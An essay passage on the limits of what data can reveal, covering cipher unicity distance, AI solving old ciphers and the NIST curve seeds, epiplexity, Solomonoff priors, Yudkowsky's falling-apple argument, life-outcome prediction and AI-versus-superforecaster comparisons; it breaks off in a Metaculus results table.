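The expected number of wrong keys left falls to 1 when n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters, which is the cipher's *unicity distance*. At 20 letters it is still about 22 million, though many of these keys give the same text because they differ only in letters that don't occur in it. At 40 letters it is about one trillionth. The calculation is rough because wrong keys don't produce random strings, but it agrees with Shannon's remark that 30 letters nearly always have a single solution while 20 usually have several.

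A one-time pad has 2^(4.7n) possible keys, so the same calculation leaves 2^(1.5n) sensible messages, and this number grows as the text gets longer.

The 28-letter figure applies to a reader who has no idea what the message is about. Someone who knows that it is either ATTACK or DEFEND needs only six letters. A simple substitution preserves repetitions, so the second and third letters of the encrypted message match only if the message is ATTACK.

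The unicity distance doesn't measure how much work it takes to find the solution. Trying all 26! keys at a billion a second would take about 13 billion years, yet people solve such puzzles in newspapers by looking for common letters and short words. Modern ciphers are designed to prevent such shortcuts. For one with a 128-bit key, the same formula gives a unicity distance of about 40 letters, so a page of coded English almost certainly has only one solution, but nobody knows a practical way to find it.

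### Old ciphers solved in 2026

Many historical ciphers turned out to be solvable by anyone with enough patience. An engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model solved it in six hours, and Church needed very little knowledge of codebreaking or the period.

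The letter had long been available in an online archive. AFP reports that deciphering it without digital tools could have taken weeks, and Church thinks historians had more important problems to solve. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," he told AFP. The letter is therefore better evidence that AI saves skilled labour than that it outdoes human experts.

A list of unsolved ciphers kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, is a harder test, because some of its entries were long-standing problems among enthusiasts. In October 2026, Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years, because there is less data that would help solve them. A short text in a complicated cipher may also fall below the unicity distance and have many sensible solutions, in which case even a correct guess could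 not be confirmed from the text alone.

Archives also contain plenty of information that nobody has had time to read. At Notre-Dame in Paris, an AI system has transcribed medieval Latin records, recognising 88% to 94% of the characters. The project covers 14,600 pages, which would take several decades to transcribe by hand. By contrast, the Herculaneum scrolls, carbonised by the eruption of Vesuvius, are too fragile to unroll, so researchers had to X-ray them before software could find the writing inside.

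### The origin of the curve seeds

Another answer had been hidden in public data for 26 years. Much of the internet's encryption relies on equations called *elliptic curves*. Many systems use curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve came with a *seed*, a 20-byte number from which a fixed procedure calculates part of the equation. The seed was supposed to show that nobody had picked the curve by hand. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried different seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

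Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee credited with generating the seeds, remembered deriving them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 prize for finding the original phrase. The prize tripled because the winners gave it to a nonprofit (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*).

An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), the employee didn't mention the joke, and the model solved the problem in less than 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

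In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own program. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd number it produced became the seed.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There are about 2^30 ways to choose a second in 1997 or 1998 and one of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, but 2^160 possible seeds. A seed from another source would match one of those combinations with probability about 2^−130.

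The small number of combinations also makes a backdoor much less plausible. In 2017, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone free to choose among 2^70 seeds could have found a curve in a small, hypothetical class of weak ones. Valsorda concludes that the NSA's 2^30 choices would not have been enough. Most experts already trusted the curves, so the discovery doesn't change how anyone should use them.

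Earlier searchers had all the evidence Claude had. Claude needed the published seeds and some general knowledge of how programmers produced random numbers in the 1990s. People who followed Solinas's recollection searched in the wrong place, and three years without a winner might easily have convinced them that the answer was lost.

The procedure yields 21 valid seeds up to the last one in use, but only 10 of them appear in the published standards. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug in the software of the time, and found none that fits well. The surviving records may not be enough to settle the question, or the right explanation may not have occurred to anyone yet.

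### How much looks random depends on the observer

An observer with limited computing power can mistake orderly data for noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure such an observer can learn.

Imagine compressing a large data set into two parts. The first is a program that predicts the data, and the second records whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program is worth having if it shortens the second part by more than its own extra length. Among all programs P that run within a given time limit, the best one minimises the expected total:

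|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to that observer. A string of alternating zeros and ones scores low on both. A record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the observer can learn only that it is random.

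Strong *pseudorandom generators* show how much the result can depend on computing power. These programs stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell apart from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key, so for them the sequence has only 128 bits of uncertainty. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to efficient programs, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. Cryptographers widely believe that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.

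In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The models trained on 100 million tokens of examples to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
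|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are deterministic. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row. Rule 30 is nearly as short to state, but its results look like noise.

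The paper calls rule 30's output intractable to predict with limited computation, which is too strong for this experiment. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the final row with 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple updates, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. By the formal definition, the output should therefore have almost no time-bounded entropy for any observer with that much time. The measured value is high because it was estimated with neural networks that had to predict the final row directly. Such an estimate is only an upper limit on the true value, so a network's failure to find a pattern doesn't show that no observer with the same computing budget could find it.

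A second experiment with rule 30 separates missing information from difficult computation more cleanly. Finzi and colleagues ran the rule for four steps on rows of 32 cells, but hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model, which had to predict the final row one cell at a time. Its total prediction error settled at h bits, the amount of information in the hidden cells, and no amount of training could reduce it further. The computation needed to reach this level grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model tried all 2^h combinations of hidden cells and discarded those that conflicted with the cells already revealed. There are 1,024 combinations for 10 hidden cells and about a million for 20.

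### Why the data-processing inequality still holds

By these measures, computation can create information. Running the pseudorandom generator raises the time-bounded entropy from 128 bits to almost a million. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about a separate unknown fact. For example, if the 128-bit key is unrelated to a patient's illness, the million-bit sequence generated from it is unrelated too.

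Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and learned to play at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It acquired megabytes of knowledge about good moves, all of which follows from the rules. But it could not have learned from self-play which opening a particular opponent had prepared.

More computation can bring a real reasoner closer to the Bayes value, but some of that value may never be attainable. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard. An efficient reasoner can be certain of the product of two given primes. Bayes' rule implies that it should be equally certain which two primes produced a given product, but it can't work that out. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no efficient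 model that predicts them correctly in the easy direction can satisfy Bayes' rule throughout.

More data can sometimes make up for limited computing resources. Suppose a lamp lights whenever an odd number of certain switches are on, and a learner has to work out from random examples which switches matter. With enough memory, the learner usually needs only slightly more examples than there are switches. But Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many examples. A learner with more memory can settle some questions with far less data, provided that data is enough to determine the answer.

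### Unused and absent information

Any decision maker's shortfall from a perfect result has two parts:

Perfect payoff − actual payoff = (perfect payoff − Bayes value) + (Bayes value − actual payoff)

The first part is due to information missing from the data, and the second, the headroom, is due to information that is in the data but unused.

Suppose an army intercepts 100 messages, each equally likely to be ATTACK or DEFEND. The enemy has encrypted 60 with one-time pads and 40 with simple substitution. An officer who can't read either kind guesses right 50 times on average. A codebreaker reads all 40 substitution messages and guesses right on about half of the other 60, averaging 70. So of the officer's 50 mistakes, 20 come from not using information in the intercepts, and the other 30 are unavoidable because the intercepts don't contain the information needed. A superintelligence would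 also average 70. To do better, the army would need new information, such as a copy of the pads.

Intelligence can recover unused information only where the computation is feasible. If the enemy had used a modern cipher for the 40 messages, the Bayes value would still be 70, but the codebreaker would do no better than the officer with today's methods. A superintelligence might find a faster way to break the cipher, if one exists.

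In practice it is often hard to tell how large each part is. For a one-time pad, a proof shows that the information is absent. Without such a proof, a long record of failure is weak evidence of absence, as the curve seeds showed, because it may only mean that nobody has tried the right method. Finding the answer proves that the information was there.

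## What prior assumptions can and cannot supply

Even a reasoner that has extracted everything from its data may be left with several explanations that fit equally well. It may have good grounds for preferring one of them, but those grounds have to come from outside the data. Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after seeing data E shows why:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

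The left-hand side is the *posterior odds*, or how many times more probable H₁ is than H₂ given the data. The first factor on the right is the *prior odds*. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under H₁ divided by their probability under H₂. If the data are equally probable under both, this ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Suppose the two hypotheses start at 3% and 1%, and the data rule out every other hypothesis. Their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%, but the odds are still 3 to 1, and any number of further observations that both hypotheses predict equally well will leave the odds unchanged.

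### General relativity from a falling apple

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people make very poor use of what they see. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends. He calls the theory "still a hypothesis under direct consideration" at that point and allows that the machine might favor Newton's mechanics.

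Taken literally, this claim is about which theories are on the machine's list. A machine that worked through every short mathematical theory would have general relativity on its list before it saw any apple. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who investigated the claim in 2023, objects that a monkey with a typewriter could also write down the equations of gravity. The important question is whether the frames would give the machine any reason to rely on those equations.

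The apple's motion gives it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. Over a fall of height h, the two theories' predictions differ by a fraction of roughly gh/c², where g is the acceleration of a falling object and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one metre:

9.8 × 1 / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

This is about one part in 10¹⁶ and shifts the apple by less than a tenth of the width of a proton. (A larger correction, about 7 parts in 10 billion, only changes the apparent strength of gravity, which the machine has to estimate from the video anyway.) If 1,000 rows of pixels cover one metre, each row spans about ten trillion times the shift. Averaging frames improves precision only with the square root of their number, so if each frame locates the apple to within a millimetre, detecting the shift would take about 10²⁶ frames, or 10¹⁷ years of video at 30 frames per second.

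titotal argues that the frames would not even favour Newton's law of gravity, which states that masses attract each other. A webcam shows that apples fall, but not that anything attracts them. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre towards the other. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder.

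Many other explanations fit the same frames. The ground might pull on all objects equally, the apple might carry something like an electric charge, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to assume that a body some 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lies out of view. titotal also reveals that the post's two sample images, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

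Some of these objections are weaker than others. A superintelligence has no reason to assume that the world ends at the edge of the picture, so a large unseen body is not so far-fetched. The spaceship is a step towards general relativity, because Einstein started from the idea that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would think of the theory, but it doesn't show that the frames would make the theory probable.

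### How much an image can reveal

Defenders of the claim reply that an image contains far more than the apple's path, including shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend light. They add that apples and cameras can exist only in a world with something like chemistry, and that a theory explaining light and chemistry may also imply relativity. They also argue that a program encoding general relativity might take up less than a kilobyte, while a few frames contain megabytes of data.

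The second reply compares the wrong quantities. Suppose the frames contain 16 million bits and the program for general relativity is 8,000 bits long. The theory would be worth including if it shortened the best description of the frames by more than 8,000 bits, but it must also be compared with other theories that shorten the description just as much. Suppose a program for Newton's theory is 500 bits shorter and predicts every pixel equally well. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, the odds of general relativity against Newton's theory start at 1 to 2⁵⁰⁰, and the frames cannot change them. titotal makes a similar point about a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which records a lot of data but very little information.

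The first reply is better, because light carries information about physics. Einstein began his work on relativity with the laws of electricity and magnetism, which also describe light. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour at each pixel, too few to show the fine structure of a spectrum. A hypothesis about the whole scene must also describe the apple, the lamp and the camera, which may take many more bits than describing the laws of physics. Nobody has calculated how far an ideal reasoner could get with a real photograph, so the most ambitious version of the claim remains open.

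Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits, writing that a bit conveys no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation. His story fits this. Aliens send humanity a picture of about 4.2 million bits by making stars flicker. After years of work, brilliant people are left with two theories, that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. A second picture arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to decide between them.

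### Simplicity as a prior

When theories fit the data equally well, any preference between them must come from the prior. The usual proposal is *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Nobody can predict anything without some such preference. After 20 video frames of a falling apple, the hypothesis that it will stop in frame 21 fits the data perfectly, and so does a list of all the pixels seen so far.

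*Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns the razor into a formula. It gives every hypothesis that a computer program can express a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program (the hypothesis's *Kolmogorov complexity*). It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and averages the hypotheses' predictions.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out a strong guarantee for such averages. The loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so the loss is one bit if p was 50% and two bits if p was 25%. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the average assigns any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. The average's total loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that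 limit is 100 bits, however long the sequence.

The guarantee doesn't assume that the truth is simple, but it covers only outcomes that eventually appear in the sequence. The sequence never includes how patients would have fared on the treatment they did not take, so a method can fully meet the guarantee and still be badly wrong about which treatment is better.

No computer can run the method exactly either, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method that gives a probability for the next bit in a sequence, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the method gave a probability of 50% or less. A universal method should eventually learn to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but the computable method never learns to predict this one, so it is not universal. Sterkenburg concludes that a later attempt to avoid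 the problem, using methods that can only be approximated, also fails.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A program never needs to be more than a fixed number of bits longer in one language than in another, because one can always add a translator, but that number can be large. If the translators between two languages are 500 bits long in each direction, changing the language can shift the odds between two theories by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

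The apple dispute has the same difficulty. Newton's law needs fewer symbols than Einstein's equations in a language with ordinary flat space built in, but the difference could shrink or even reverse in a language with curved geometry built in, where Einstein's equations fit on one short line.

With enough data, the choice of language stops affecting predictions. But *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that, for a short sequence, one can always pick a language that leads to any prediction one likes. It recommends putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, at the start of the sequence. This is sensible, but it can't help choose between hypotheses that predict all of this knowledge equally well, so any preference between them that comes from the language is permanent.

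A prior that favours hypotheses with short descriptions can do great harm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to maximise its rewards. Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button every day and can earn between 0 and 1 each time. In its language, one hypothesis is very short: pressing the right button ends all rewards for ever. If the agent gives this a probability of 99%, it expects at most 0.01 a day from pressing right, so it will keep pressing left as long as that pays more than 0.01. The results of pressing left are equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the probability stays at 99%. Pressing right would settle the question, but it would end all rewards if the hypothesis is true.

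*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers excluding such perverse languages by requiring a short translator to and from some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds that two standard defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Its supporters say that different languages lead to the same predictions in the end, and that computers can approximate the method. But the computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions.

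The problem also affects attempts to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Intelligence of agent π = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The definition treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many settings, and it applies to both people and machines. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the entire score, although nearly all environments are more complex. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one can choose the language so that an agent's score depends almost entirely on any single environment. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, which has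 the highest possible score in its own language, can score close to the minimum in another. A high score therefore shows that an agent suits a particular prior, which may not suit the world.

### Does simplicity point to the truth?

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth and that this basic principle needs no further support. Manski replies that the word is vague and that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines simplicity. Dominitz and Manski extend the objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, noting that simple things combine into complex ones throughout nature, as molecules form cells and people form societies.

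That observation is the weakest part of their case. A short program can produce very complicated results, as rule 30 did in the experiments with cellular automata, so a complex world doesn't show that its basic laws are complex. There is also an argument for a modest form of the razor. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 rival hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more. Any hypothesis with a longer description than all of these must have a probability below 1%, whatever language the descriptions are written in. But a particular complex theory can still be more probable than a particular simple one, so we can't use this argument to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's.

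Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, offers a different defence, based on the mathematics of machine learning. It concerns the simplicity of a whole set of rules, measured by the set's *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. A follow-up paper by Sterkenburg illustrates this with a program that must recognise sea bass in underwater photographs from two features, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness of the picture. The VC dimension is 3 if the program can only draw a straight line between bass and everything else, but infinite if it can draw any polynomial curve, which lets it fit every chance pattern in its training photographs.

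If a set of rules has a low VC dimension and there are enough examples, the rule that does best on the examples will, with high probability, be nearly as good on new ones as any rule in the set. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. This measure doesn't depend on the language the rules are written in, but it differs from what most people mean by simplicity. A set of ten very complicated rules counts as simple because it is small, while the set of all sine waves, which vary in only one number, has an infinite VC dimension.

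Sterkenburg says the argument doesn't assume the truth is simple, and Dominitz and Manski quote this with approval. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the set contains a good rule, since every straight line may be bad at separating bass from other fish. Here, simplicity protects against mistaking noise for a pattern, a danger that also shrinks as the data grow. Two rules that always make the same predictions have the same error rate, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

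The philosopher Daniel Herrmann disputed that learning theory supports even that much, claiming that one could design equally efficient algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out parts of the theory that make such algorithms impossible. But they too defend a preference for simplicity as a practical basis for building algorithms, not as a reason to believe that simple hypotheses are true.

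Manski also asks why a decision maker should pick one hypothesis. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to do so even though the choice must be partly arbitrary. A decision maker can instead compare its options under every hypothesis consistent with the data, as the health service did with its two treatments. Solomonoff's method averages over all the hypotheses instead of picking one, but its recommendations can still depend heavily on the weights.

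When several hypotheses fit the data, choosing between them often doesn't matter, because they recommend the same action. Newton's and Einstein's theories agree on where to hold your hands to catch an apple. They disagree about satellite navigation, where clocks in orbit gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, but the clocks provide data that separate the theories. The choice is difficult when the hypotheses recommend different actions and no available data separate them. Simplicity is least reliable as a guide in these cases. For instance, the assumption that data are missing at random is very simple but can still lead to the worse treatment.

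### What broad knowledge adds

A well-informed person can often choose better than a poorly informed one who has seen the same records. Suppose two treatments are equally likely to be the better one, and the hospital's records would look the same either way. Someone who knows only the records has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. A colleague also remembers a laboratory study whose result would occur 80% of the time if A were better and 20% of the time if B were. That result makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of A, so the colleague can choose A with an 80% chance of being correct.

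The limit on what the records can reveal still holds here, because the colleague has more information than the records provide. Much of what people call a good prior is evidence of this kind, gathered earlier and elsewhere. Each piece of evidence counts only once. If five articles all report the same laboratory study, reading all five doesn't raise the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The study must also apply to the patients in question, and that assumption may itself need evidence.

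Knowledge can also add hypotheses to the list. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that, besides the known rivals to a theory, there are probably many more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive." Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence, in decision theory, is largely the ability to draw up a realistic list of states. Omitting realistic states makes some options look worse than others in every state when they are not, while including unrealistic ones keeps bad options under consideration.

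In the original example with two types of illness, the doctor had no test and gave everyone A, for an expected payoff of 0.60. Now suppose a colleague suspects there is a third type, which B does not cure and for which A does three times as much harm as a cure does good. If the third type accounts for 10% of patients and the other two keep their proportions, A's expected payoff falls to 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24, while B's falls only from 0.40 to 0.36. The doctor should then switch to B, even without seeing any new patients. But suspecting that a third type exists does not establish that it accounts for 10% of patients, and at 4% A would still be the better choice.

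A new hypothesis is most useful when existing data can test it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Some attributed the difference to an unseen planet. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, which made the old observation strong evidence for the new theory. A superintelligence with the same astronomical records might have found the theory decades earlier. With only the three frames of the apple, it could have written the same equations but would have had no comparable evidence for them.

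New options can help even without new information to distinguish the hypotheses. For example, starting everyone on A and switching those who don't recover to B would cure both original types without a test. But someone has to think of the plan, and it works only if delaying B does no harm, which requires separate evidence.

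## How close predictors are to the limit: life outcomes and world events

Outside textbook examples like the two treatments, anyone calculating a Bayes value has to estimate the probabilities from past cases. That works well when the signal is a test with two results. But when it is thousands of facts about a person, hardly anyone else will match that person exactly, so nobody can count how often people with identical records had different outcomes.

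Researchers can still measure how accurately a given method predicts new cases. If accuracy is the payoff, the Bayes value must be at least as high as the best result so far, allowing for chance, but no such result sets an upper limit on it. When many methods level off at about the same accuracy, they may have used all the relevant information in the data, or they may share a weakness. The neural networks that made no progress on rule 30 had also levelled off, even though the starting row completely determined the answer.

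One common weakness is a shortage of past cases. Suppose a pupil's grades depend entirely on the combination of 20 yes-or-no facts, with no simpler rule to describe the pattern. Someone who knew the pattern could predict every pupil's grades perfectly. But there are about a million combinations, and a researcher with records of 2,000 past pupils has seen at most 0.2% of them, so every method will do badly on the rest. Statisticians call the resulting error *learning error*. *Irreducible error* is the error that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how the records relate to the outcomes. A superintelligence with the same 2,000 records would also have a large learning error, unless it knew something about the pattern from elsewhere.

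### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt to find the limit on predicting people's life outcomes took place in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The study's staff had interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes, and tested the children's development.

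The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15. Competitors received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers used the other half to judge the predictions. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions. Their score was:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average for everyone)

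A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The last column of the table shows how much the best models reduce the typical size of an error, calculated as 1 − √(1 − R²).

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship in the household | 0.23 | 12% |
| Child's grade point average | 0.19 | 10% |
| Child's grit (perseverance), eviction, caregiver's job training | 0.05 to 0.06 | About 3% |
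| Caregiver's layoff | 0.03 | 1.5% |

The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best submissions did only somewhat better, although many used complex machine learning and could draw on thousands of variables. The best submissions' scores are also slightly too high, because the organisers used the same families to score the 160 submissions and to pick the best.

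Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the team making the prediction. Cautious predictions produce this pattern whether or not some lives are inherently unpredictable. About 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction. If every team gives every family a 6% chance of eviction, the squared error is 0.88 for each evicted family and less than 0.004 for each of the others. The teams' errors would therefore be just as similar if they had all overlooked the same useful clue.

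The eviction rate comes from *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which notes that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes when some are much rarer than others. A model with a low R² can also be useful. For eviction, a model would have an R² of 0.05 if it separated a tenth of families, with a 22% risk, from the rest, with a 4% risk. An agency with money to help a tenth of the families could use it to reach more than a third of those facing eviction, instead of the tenth it would reach by choosing at random.

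The sociologist Sara McLanahan, who co-wrote the study, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### More interviews, more models and other records

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to look for sources of both irreducible error and learning error. They used the results of the Challenge to choose families who might be especially informative. A preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), reports 114 interviews with 73 people.

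Some of the error in the Challenge is irreducible because the records stop at age 9. They can't include a parent's illness or a change of school at 12, except through earlier signs that it was coming. Interviews can uncover influences that the questionnaires missed. But people explain their lives knowing how things turned out, so a convincing story doesn't show how much the same facts would have improved a forecast made in advance.

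Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested whether the six outcomes in the Challenge were unusually difficult to predict. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from honours courses to household income, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. They spent hundreds of hours preparing the data, which they believe is far more than any team spent in 2017. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the complex procedure usually did little better than a simple one. On the original six, the complex procedure did about as well as the best entries in the Challenge.

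This makes it less likely that the low scores came from an unlucky choice of outcomes or from careless work. It is weaker evidence about the limit than one might expect from the number of models, because the models had a lot in common. They all learned from the same 2,121 families, half of the available sample, and used methods that were standard when the project began. Each could use at most 50 variables, which the software chose by how closely each one was associated with the outcome on its own. A variable that matters only in combination with another would usually be left out, and then none of the thousands of models could use it.

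Cantrell and colleagues cite recent studies of other records that typically find low predictability, although the results vary between outcomes and data sets. However, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models could use essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments could, or better. The Fragile Families competitors had neither essays nor genetic data.

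The essay study changed both the data and the method. An essay contains information that a questionnaire leaves out, but earlier software could not have extracted as much of it. Education and test scores may also be easier to predict than evictions or layoffs. The study shows that poor predictions from one set of records don't imply poor predictions from another, but it doesn't show that the Challenge's competitors missed anything in their data.

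### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

World events allow a more direct comparison of human and machine reasoning, because both can read much the same news. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Narayanan also helped design the Fragile Families Challenge.

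They reasoned that such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already "essentially near that limit." They acknowledged that the prediction was imprecise, because it was unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

A standard measure of accuracy, the *Brier score*, shows why the claim is hard to test. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the best probability anyone could give with the available data is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of:

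p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Better forecasting can reduce only the second term. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. That difference is small compared with the luck in individual results, so detecting it takes about 660 such questions at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by 10 percentage points on every question in a 100-question tournament and still appear to be at the limit.

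The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are generated from data series such as stock prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

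The human forecasts in this comparison dated from 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for people and machines having answered different questions. It warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound, especially when the comparison is used to test a prediction about teams.

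The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters and bots on the same questions at the same time. In the spring of 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 shared questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The table shows how the bot team's median or average forecast performed against the professionals' in each season.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
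|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

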